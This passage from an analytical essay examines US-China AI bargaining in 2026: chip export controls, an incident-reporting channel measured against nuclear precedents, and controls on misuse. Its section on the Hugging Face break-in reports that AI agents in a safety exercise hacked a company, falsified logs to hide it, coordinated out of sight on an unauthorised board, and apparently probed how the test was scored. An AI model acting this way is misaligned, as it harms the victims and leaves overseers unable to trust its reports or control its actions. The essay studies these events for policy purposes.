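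Powell questions how often his own condition holds, because a shift in power larger than the whole surplus is very large, and a state that sees one coming can usually spend more on its own power to offset it. AI might be an exception if a lead in AI makes it easier to extend that lead. Nobody knows yet whether it does, but a government that believes it does has reason to distrust the leading state's promises now.

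Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* tested Fearon's 1995 model on two groups of 36 students. In each round, player A proposed how to divide a prize worth 1, and player B accepted or rejected the offer. A rejection cost both players 0.2, and a computer then drew a winner, who kept the whole prize in that round and all later ones. A's chance of winning the draw was 30% in the first round and 70% afterwards, so B was the stronger player only in the first round. The chance of another round was 30% in one group and 70% in the other.

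When the chance of another round is 70%, B should reject any first offer. Rejecting brings B an expected total of about 2.1, while accepting even the entire first prize brings about 1.6, because A will then offer so little from the second round on. When the chance is 30%, the later rounds count for less, and B should accept any first offer of 0.73 or more.

Each student played every other student in a session of twelve, and then they all did it again.

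| First-round offers that B rejected | 70% chance of another round | 30% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| First time through, all offers | 54% | 55% |
| Second time through, all offers | 63% | 51% |
| Second time through, offers of 0.7 or more | 61% | 35% |

The model predicted behavior poorly at first and better once the players had experience. On the second run, the difference between the groups could still be chance when all offers are counted (p = 0.08), but is unlikely to be chance for generous offers (p below 0.01). The model predicted that B would reject every offer in one group and reach a deal in the other, and the results fell well short of that. In the group where a deal should have been possible, A offered 0.63 on average even on the second run, which was too little under the model. Every player faced the same shift in power, so the results can't show how much damage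 the shift does by itself.

A leader can ease the problem by handing over more at the start. Powell mentions borrowing against future income and aid from third parties as ways to do this. But if Besk is giving up its laboratories for good, money today may not be enough. Besk may want something it could still use if Arland broke its word.

### What the receiver could do with it

A transfer is power sharing if it changes the balance of power between giver and receiver, and benefit sharing in the narrow sense if it leaves that balance roughly the same. The line is blurred, because enough money can pay for an army if the giver has no way to recover it. Which kind of sharing a transfer is depends mostly on whether the receiver could use it against the giver and whether the giver could take it back.

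Suppose Arland's AI discovers a cheap malaria drug, and Arland gives Besk the formula. Arland can't take the formula back, but Besk can do little with it except cure people. A healthier workforce would make Besk slightly stronger, but few governments would object to the gift for that reason. If the system that found the drug could also design poisons, however, giving Besk a copy of it would give Besk that ability too.

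Customers who pay for access to a model usually send it requests over the internet, while the model runs on the company's computers. The company can monitor the requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. If Arland's government arranges cheap access for Besk's schools and tax offices, this is benefit sharing, and it may increase Arland's power, because Besk comes to depend on a service that Arland can switch off. If Besk's army uses the account to look for security holes in Arland's networks, Besk gains power until someone notices and cuts off access.

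A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own machines and try to remove its safeguards, and the company can't recall the copies. Releasing the weights of an old model may give Besk nothing new, but releasing those of Arland's best model could wipe out much of Arland's lead if Besk has enough chips to run it. An open release also makes the model available to every other country and to any criminal group with the equipment to run it.

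Advanced chips can train a system that reads X-rays or one that guides missiles, and the buyer decides which. The seller has little control over the chips after the sale, but they go out of date, so one sale doesn't determine the balance of power for long. Whether a sale shares power also depends on who receives the chips. A thousand chips for a small ally's universities would be benefit sharing, but a large supply to Besk, Arland's only serious rival, could be power sharing.

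A transfer that is safe for the giver tends to offer the receiver little security. Arland can offer Besk access to a model without much worry because it can end that access, but for the same reason Besk would be unwise to close its laboratories in exchange. Chips or model weights would be a more convincing offer because they are harder to take back, which also gives Arland more reason to withhold them.

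### American chips in China

Advanced chips are the clearest example of an AI good that governments treat as a source of power. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), Gregory Allen, a technology analyst who helped develop AI weapons at the US Defense Department, says the US and China agree that these chips are "foundational to the future of military superiority".

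The United States began restricting sales of these chips to China in 2022. In December 2025, after a meeting with Xi, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review exports of the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms. Exports must not reduce the supply to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers. Chinese buyers have to follow screening procedures. A third party tests the chips in the United States, and H200s that pass through the country on their way to China incur a 25% tariff.

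American policy has been to allow sales to China of chips that are useful but well behind the best. The administration never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell its newer Blackwell chips. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The approved quantities were still large. House committee records described in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) show licences for 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips companies had asked to send. The licences included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some approved buyers were added to that list only after getting their licences.

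In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals the maximum output of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, are exempt. The department also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion.

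The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a significant change of policy for that reason. The rule also affects some access to finished models, since a licence is required when a data centre's remote computing is used to train or supply models for Chinese entities, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The seller's ability to withdraw paid access is therefore not enough to make that access only a share of the gains.

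US officials have given reasons both for selling chips to China and for withholding them. In January, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that shutting his company out of China gives the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected home market in which to improve. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against tighter controls. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) put restriction first, saying that it wanted to stop companies from getting round existing limits and to keep sensitive technology from threatening national security. Both sides of the American debate appeal to relative gains, but they disagree over whether selling chips or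 withholding them leaves the United States further ahead.

China has objected to the controls and also restricted the chips it is allowed to buy. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, to "firmly safeguard national sovereignty, security, and development interests", according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes the restrictions to China's wish to depend less on American technology, at a time when Chinese companies want more computing power. China may also have been protecting its own chipmakers. But its caution makes sense as a response to changing US rules, which Washington loosened in January and tightened in November.

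The licensed trade had almost stopped by then. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but said on 17 November, without explaining why, that it was no longer shipping them. Congress may soon make the controls harder to relax. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but leave the H200 under case-by-case review, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Another would require chipmakers to track where their chips are, though a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing.

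Relative gains don't explain all of this. The January terms brought the US government tariff revenue and followed months of lobbying by Nvidia. The November rule came days after Huang temporarily lost his job in a scandal involving Megaspeed, a customer that American authorities suspected of smuggling chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The controls also haven't kept the two countries' capabilities as far apart as supporters of the controls intended. Allen says that billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips have reached China, and that some are at military research organisations.

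The November rule took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the two leaders still promised greater cooperation on AI. This fits Powell's argument that rivals can cooperate on one matter while fighting over another that affects their military strength. The promise is weak evidence for that argument, though, because it was general and required neither government to give anything up.

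## Agreements to report incidents

Two months before the general promise in Shenzhen, the United States and China agreed on something more specific, a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. Such a channel is hard to put into practice because a warning has to pass through several people before it reaches the other government.

### How a warning gets from a laboratory to a foreign government

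Suppose that an AI agent being tested at a laboratory in Arland gets onto the open internet and breaks into the computers that run a port in Besk. Five things have to happen before the governments of Arland and Besk can deal with the incident together.

1. The laboratory notices. Its engineers see unexpected traffic and trace it to their own agent. If they miss it, Arland's government has nothing to pass on, and the port's staff see only an attack from an unknown source.
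2. The laboratory tells its own government. If no law requires this, its lawyers may prefer to repair the fault and say nothing, especially if the port could sue.
3. Officials in Arland compare the incident with an agreed threshold. Without one, cautious officials might forward every minor fault until Besk stops reading them, while others might sit on a serious case because nobody has told them that it counts.
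4. A named official warns a named counterpart in Besk. If neither side has appointed anyone, the message goes through an embassy and may spend Monday in an inbox.
5. Someone in Besk answers, describes what is happening at the port and asks what to disconnect. If nobody answers, Arland can't tell whether Besk has taken the event for an accident or is preparing to retaliate.

The last two steps have failed in practice. In January 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and Russian officers activated the briefcase that President Yeltsin would have used to order a nuclear strike. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China declined, even though the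 two countries already had a defence telephone link.

Besk may also answer the call but not believe Arland's explanation, since a government that had attacked the port on purpose would also claim it was an accident. Arland could support its account by handing over the agent's logs, but Besk would learn a good deal from them about how the system works.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest example so far of an event that a channel might have to handle involved two companies. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July 2026 and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages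 and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test's scorer worked.

The dates of the attack are the most relevant details for a channel between governments. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press accounts of it, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing could have known about a coordinated attack for days while nobody in Washington was able to explain it. In an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche writes that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure,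 it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

The break-in can't have started the process that led to the channel, because the two presidents had agreed in May to hold talks on AI, two months before it happened. But it may well have persuaded officials to put an alert system on the agenda in September. Analysts and journalists have connected the break-in to the channel, though the official announcements mention no particular incident. Bessent came closest when he listed uncontrollable autonomous agents among the subjects that future talks might cover, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He also listed the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, which has little to do with Hugging Face.

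Even a finished agreement might not have required a call in this case. Hugging Face is an American company, and the AI agents that broke into it were also American. Chinese developers publish models there, so China had some interest in knowing what the agents had touched, but a rule for incidents that cross borders could easily have excluded this one.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

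Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks about AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to a Xinhua report on the website of China's State Council, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks started four months later as part of trade negotiations in New York. Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials on 20 September, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The discussion did not cover chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

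China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The mechanism was then in its eighth round, so the AI talks gained a regular forum and officials who already knew each other. But the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, and if the two governments stop talking about tariffs, AI officials may stop meeting too.

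The agreement came at the Washington summit and is very short. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published on 25 September, announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of what Trump calls super intelligence, or SI. The next exchange would take place by November. The two countries had also "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The official Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), has the same content but uses the term "artificial intelligence".

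The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry did not adopt it, replying only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The choice is mostly a matter of taste, since the American administration uses "super intelligence" and "AI" for the same technology. But a rule on which incidents to report will need a shared description of the systems it covers, and "super intelligence" could suggest a much smaller group.

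The announcement set no duty to report. Eight days later, on 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the notification system as something Washington would propose. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the countries were establishing a direct way for either government to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That is close to a duty, but only one of the two governments had stated it, and in a speech. Bessent also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working.

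The November summit added little. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on the 19th, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding on military AI that Bessent described. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what these would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) lists China among the participants.

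In early December 2026 the governments had still only announced the channel. They had published no threshold, named no staff and set no rule on what should follow an alert. Officials may have settled some of this in private, but companies can't comply with a threshold until they know what it is.

Experts interviewed by VOA suggested thresholds for reporting that would produce very different agreements. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Hugging Face agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead, Triolo's rule would have required a call, while Chan's might not have, depending on the damage. Melanie Sisson,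 also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and thought anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. A notification rule would work less well for deliberate attacks, because a government has no reason to announce an attack it ordered, though it might warn the other side about one by criminals on its territory.

### What companies must report at home

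A government can pass on only what it knows, so the channel depends on national reporting rules that neither country wrote for this purpose.

The United States has no general federal law that requires AI companies to report incidents. The most relevant rule is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that took a week to trace an attack to its own agents, as OpenAI did, and then used the full 15 days would report it more than three weeks after the attack ended. The emergency services office may forward the report to the federal government but doesn't have to. New York's RAISE Act, due to take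 effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

California's definition also leaves gaps. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially greater. The falsified logs at Hugging Face might fit this category, but a company could dispute that. An agent that quietly read a foreign ministry's files and did nothing else might not fit any category, even though the ministry would want to be told.

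China has shorter deadlines, but for a different kind of event. Cyberspace Administration of China rules that took effect in November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report a major cybersecurity incident within one hour, and most other network operators to do so within four. The rules mainly concern damage to the operator's own network. If a Chinese laboratory's agent escaped and attacked an American company without damaging the laboratory's own systems, the laboratory might not have to report the attack.

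Both governments could borrow from the work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) sets out 29 pieces of information for an incident report, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses the framework. The OECD also distinguishes an AI incident, in which a system has caused harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. If agents entered a dam's control system but changed nothing, that would be a hazard, so a reporting channel limited to incidents would not cover it. The framework is voluntary, however, and China is not an OECD member.

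### Three nuclear precedents

Governments have faced these problems before with nuclear weapons and reactors, and built the channel and the duty to use it at different times.

| Agreement | What came before | What states must report |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow-Washington hotline, 20 June 1963 | Cuban missile crisis, eight months earlier | Nothing |
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 30 September 1971 | Two years of talks on limiting missiles | Nuclear weapons incidents and warning-system alarms that could start a war, and some missile launches |
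| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 26 September 1986 | Chernobyl, five months earlier | Accidents whose radioactive release could matter to safety in another state |
| US-China AI channel, announced 25 September 2026 | No event that either government has named | Not settled in public |

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's long messages. The memorandum that the American and Soviet governments signed the following June specified a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio link through Tangier, and teleprinters for both alphabets. Each government had to make sure that messages reached its leader promptly, but neither had to send any. Operators tested the line every hour, and the two leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of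 June 1967.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Accidents Measures Agreement eight years after they set up their hotline. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. They also had to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if this created the same risk. Each had to announce planned missile launches that would leave its own territory in the other's direction. Urgent messages were to go mainly over the hotline, and the state whose weapon was involved had to try to make it harmless.

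Several of these terms would suit AI. A government could promise to shut down a runaway agent as well as report it, or to announce a risky test of autonomous hacking in advance. The rule on warning systems is especially useful because it requires the side that sees something strange to report it, even if that side doesn't know the cause. In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew about the attack before the developer had traced it, so a duty that applied only to the developer's government would have taken effect too late.

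The 1971 agreement also came eight months before the first treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles. Negotiators on the two subjects worked alongside each other and finished the notification rules first. This matches the order expected for AI, though it doesn't show why the notification rules came first. The superpowers may have agreed on them early because they had little to quarrel about, or because the agreement constrained neither much, since it let each judge for itself whether an incident could start a war.

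The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing in public until the 28th, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had set off radiation alarms. Government experts drafted the notification convention in Vienna in less than four weeks that summer. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted it on 26 September, and it took effect a month later. The accident had made the lack of a rule look very harmful, which in Fearon's model should shorten the bargaining. The drafters could also build on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on the same subject in 1985. An AI accident might lead to a treaty as quickly if someone has already written similar guidelines.

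The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to notify "forthwith" any country that an accident may physically affect, directly or through the IAEA. The state must send details including the time, place and nature of the accident and the likely spread of the release. States must also respond to requests for more information and name contact points, and the IAEA must keep its own contact point available at all hours. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, which protected military secrets and made the convention easier for the nuclear powers to sign.

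Its threshold is vague, though, and the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether it was met. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no state reported an accident. Scientists later traced the probable source to the southern Urals, and Russia denied responsibility. Even without a report, other countries could measure the particles and use wind records to estimate where they came from. Investigators can sometimes trace a computer intrusion too, but an attacker can route it through machines in other countries, and some victims never notice it. A vague threshold would therefore do more damage in an AI agreement.

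The convention is also open to every state. An AI agreement with that feature would fit China's stated position better than a bilateral channel does. Asked in September whether the dialogue with Washington was enough for global AI governance, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). But two governments can set up a telephone line faster than many states can agree on a convention. The Moscow hotline opened ten weeks after the signing. Ten weeks after the Washington announcement, in early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly said that its AI channel was open. The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI channel, because the governments had already settled the hotline's technical details when they announced it in 1963.

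### What a warning gives away

A rival can learn from an incident report what a system can do. If Arland reports that one of its agents got through the defences of Besk's port in twenty minutes, Besk learns how skilled the agent is as well as where its port is weak. Besk may be able to estimate how far ahead Arland's laboratories are, or ask for technical details that help its own companies. The state with more frontier laboratories will usually have more such reports to make.

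Suppose Arland's laboratories cause nine incidents a year that affect Besk, three of them serious, while Besk's cause three that affect Arland, one of them serious. A warning is worth 10 to the state that receives it if the incident is serious, and 1 if it is minor. Each report also reveals some of the sender's secrets.

| Threshold | Cost of each report | Arland gets | Besk gets |
|---|---|---|---|
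| Serious incidents only | 1 | 7 | 29 |
| All incidents | 1 | 3 | 33 |
| Serious incidents only | 2 | 4 | 28 |
| All incidents | 2 | −6 | 30 |

When a report costs 1, both states prefer either threshold to no agreement, but they have a mild distributive dispute because Arland wants the high threshold and Besk the low one. Each state gains 4 more from its preferred deal than from the other, and each year without a deal, Arland forgoes at least 3 and Besk at least 29. On Fearon's assumptions, with a 5% discount rate and no other loss from delay, the average wait would be 4 / (0.05 × 32), or 2.5 years, compared with 40 years in the earlier example, where the two deals were further apart. When a report costs 2, the low threshold leaves Arland worse off than no agreement, so Besk can no longer hold out for it and only the high threshold remains.

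Arland may also care about relative gains, since Besk benefits far more in every row of the table. With a cost of 1 and the high threshold, Arland would reject the deal if it subtracted even a quarter of Besk's gain from its own. But Arland has little reason to subtract any of Besk's gain, because Besk could use only the information about Arland's systems against it, and the table already counts that as a cost.

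The example leaves out an important benefit to the sender, which is that if Besk is going to discover the break-in anyway, Arland can explain it before Besk mistakes it for an attack. Even without an agreement, a government has good reason to report an incident its rival would notice, but much less reason to report one that would otherwise stay hidden. Disputes over the reporting threshold are mostly about these hidden incidents, where cheating is also hardest to detect.

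The United States has more frontier companies than China, so it resembles Arland. Yet Bessent proposed the alert system, which counts against a simple prediction that the country with more to report will resist. American officials may think they can choose a threshold that reveals little, or they may worry more about a misunderstanding than about secrets. They may also want to write the rules while they are ahead. Bessent said he didn't think there would be AI talks with China if China were in the lead, and that the United States would put in its own best practices and values and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

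China has a different reason to want a channel. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the May summit, writes that Beijing fears American companies will develop powerful cyber tools and keep them from China, while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure remain exposed. The lack of a channel may therefore hurt China more than the United States. In Fearon's terms, this would give Washington more bargaining power over the threshold, and China might accept a narrower rule than it wants.

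However, neither government has publicly described such an argument, and ten weeks is too short to infer one. A simpler explanation for the slow progress is that officials have a lot of practical work to do, though distrust could also slow them. According to EconoTimes, Chan thinks cooperation might begin with small exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder even these.

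The channel may instead have been announced early because it asked so little of either government. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, said that the limited results in September might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risks the "low-hanging fruit". Both spoke before the Shenzhen summit, and nothing published since shows that the channel has become more demanding. VOA reports their remarks and Triolo's view that the channel could stay useful when tension is high if the two governments find a way to protect sensitive information.

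A first AI agreement could fix the contents of a report in advance, as the Chernobyl convention does. Reports could include the time of the incident, the networks affected and the steps that would shut the agent out, but leave out the model's design and test results. Some information would still leak, because instructions for shutting an agent out usually show how it got in.

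## Misuse controls and pledges of human control

A report on how an AI agent broke into a port could help a criminal gang as much as a rival government. Arland and Besk may not trust each other with such details, but neither wants the gang to have them. This shared interest is the main reason to expect rivals to agree on misuse controls early.

### When both rivals fear the same gang

Suppose laboratories in Arland and Besk both have models that can find security holes in banking software. The argument that the two governments can agree to guard these models has four premises:

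- A gang with such a model could rob banks in both countries.
- Neither government wants to use the gang against the other.
- A leak from either country is enough to arm the gang.
- Guarding the models leaves the balance of power between Arland and Besk as it was.

If all four are true, the deal is easy to keep. Say stopping the gang is worth 10 a year to each state, and controls cost each state 2.

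| | Besk adopts controls | Besk does not |
|---|---|---|
| Arland adopts controls | 8, 8 | −2, 0 |
| Arland does not | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If Besk adopts controls, Arland gets 8 by doing the same and nothing by leaving its models unguarded, so neither state gains by cheating. Under the cap on computing power, by contrast, each did better by cheating whatever the other did. Game theorists call the situation in this table an assurance game. A state drops its controls only if it doubts that the other's exist or work, so the two governments need ways to reassure each other more than punishments.

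This result depends heavily on assuming that one leak is enough. Suppose instead that each state's controls stop half of the gang's attacks, whatever the other state does, and that stopping each half is worth 5 to both states. If controls cost 2, each state would adopt them without an agreement. If they cost 6, both states would get 4 by adopting them, but a state that cheated would get 5 and leave the other with −1. This would again be a prisoner's dilemma, and the two states would need to monitor each other.

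Governments also don't always want to stop every gang, and some might tolerate or hire hackers who rob only foreigners. A government may see its rival as part of the threat, too. In November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times. If American officials believe this, an agreement about third parties would address only some of their concerns.

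The premises hold better for biological and nuclear weapons than for hacking, because a terrorist group with a deadly virus threatens everyone, while a skilled hacker may be working for one of the two governments. Asia Society suggests that nuclear, biological and similar dangers may be the easiest early subject for technical exchange, because neither country wants such capabilities to spread to third parties. China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists misuse in the nuclear, biological and chemical fields. Hacking is more sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure and American complaints about distillation (training a model on a better model's answers).

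The United States has some experience with nuclear misuse controls that it could share. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for America's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. It also worked with Anthropic on classifiers, filters that detect dangerous nuclear requests. Asia Society reports that other American developers are learning the method through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. American officials could show Chinese developers how to build such a filter without giving them a better model, although a detailed filter might reveal some of the knowledge it blocks.

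### What the two governments said in Beijing

The clearest statement on misuse came on 14 May 2026, during the Beijing summit, when Bessent said that the United States and China would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Anthropic's Mythos model had just exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and American officials feared that criminals or terrorists could use the model to disrupt financial markets. According to AsiaOne, the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to repair their systems.

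Neither government repeated this in its official account. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers beef, rare earths and 200 Boeing aircraft but does not mention AI. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI. According to Xinhua, he said the two countries needed to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance, but the report of his remarks does not mention non-state actors.

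An expert quoted by DigiChina says that Beijing has a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, escalating cyberattacks and crisis communication, because American cyber tools endanger Chinese networks. But Beijing also hopes that AI agents will let it leap ahead, so the same expert expects it to write rules for them while speeding up their use.

The governments have added little since May. Shortly before the September talks, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Washington was willing to discuss common dangers. Bessent later named the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as a possible subject. Yet the two official passages on AI from the Washington summit, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide only for a dialogue and the incident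 channel. According to The Straits Times, Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The exchange of pre-release testing methods that Bessent expected in November could help prevent misuse, since a company has to know whether its model can help build a weapon before it decides who may use it. But two governments can compare tests without either restricting any models.

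By early December 2026 only the American side had described the protocol in public, so it had barely reached the announced stage. To specify it, the two governments would have to agree on which models it covers, who counts as a non-state actor and what companies must do.

American secrecy makes the first of these difficult. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified test of advanced hacking skills to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before release. Officials keep the test secret because a published threshold could reveal what American agencies know about attack and defence. A joint rule needs a threshold that both governments can see, so Washington would have to share part of its test or accept a cruder measure, such as the computing power used to train a model.

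### Who bears the cost

The strongest objection to the argument from common enemies is to its fourth premise. A rule about who may use a model also determines who may sell or publish it, and this can change the balance between rivals. The size of this effect varies by control. In the invented figures below, each control prevents harm worth 10 a year to each state. Arland's companies mostly sell access to their models, while Besk's mostly publish the weights.

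| Control | Who bears most of the cost | Arland gets | Besk gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | DNA manufacturers and their customers in both countries | 9 | 9 |
| Customer checks | Companies that sell access, mostly in Arland | 7 | 9 |
| Strict limits on releasing weights | Developers of open models, mostly in Besk | 12 | 2 |

Laboratories can order DNA from a manufacturer by sending it the genetic sequence they want. To screen an order, the manufacturer compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the buyer is before shipping. Screening matters for AI because a terrorist who gets a virus design from a model still needs the materials to make it. The manufacturer pays for staff and software, and honest laboratories sometimes wait longer for a delivery, but AI companies don't lose any sales.

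The dispute over DNA screening is therefore more likely to be between careful and careless manufacturers than between AI powers. A manufacturer that refuses suspicious orders loses them to one that doesn't, so it has a reason to want the same rule everywhere. Washington and Beijing did not mention DNA screening in the AI passages they published after the summits of 2026. Officials may have seen it as a matter for health agencies, but the omission suggests that a fair division of costs, with little left to dispute, is not enough to put a subject on the agenda early. Screening also does nothing about hacking, the danger that worried American officials in May.

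Customer checks work only where the developer keeps the model on its own computers. In the table, Arland's companies lose 3 because some customers dislike proving who they are and others fail the checks. Besk has few such companies and loses only 1.

The figures change if the checks also shut out Besk's honest customers. In June 2026 the US government used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. According to Asia Society, the concern was that foreign adversaries and non-state actors could "jailbreak" the model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. A rule like this treats a Chinese bank looking for holes in its own software much like a gang trying to rob it. China would have little reason to consider this a shared control, since it leaves Chinese networks exposed to the tools Beijing fears.

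Asia Society thinks the order may also have led companies and national leaders around the world to consider Chinese open models, which an American order can't switch off. If they moved to those models, they left a service that the developer could monitor for copies that nobody can monitor, which is a poor result for an order meant to control misuse.

Limits on releasing weights would remove that alternative, and they would most hurt developers of open models, many of whom are Chinese. In the table, Besk's developers lose 8 under a strict limit because they lose their main way of reaching users abroad. Arland's companies lose 1 by complying but gain 3 in new business, so Arland ends up with 12.

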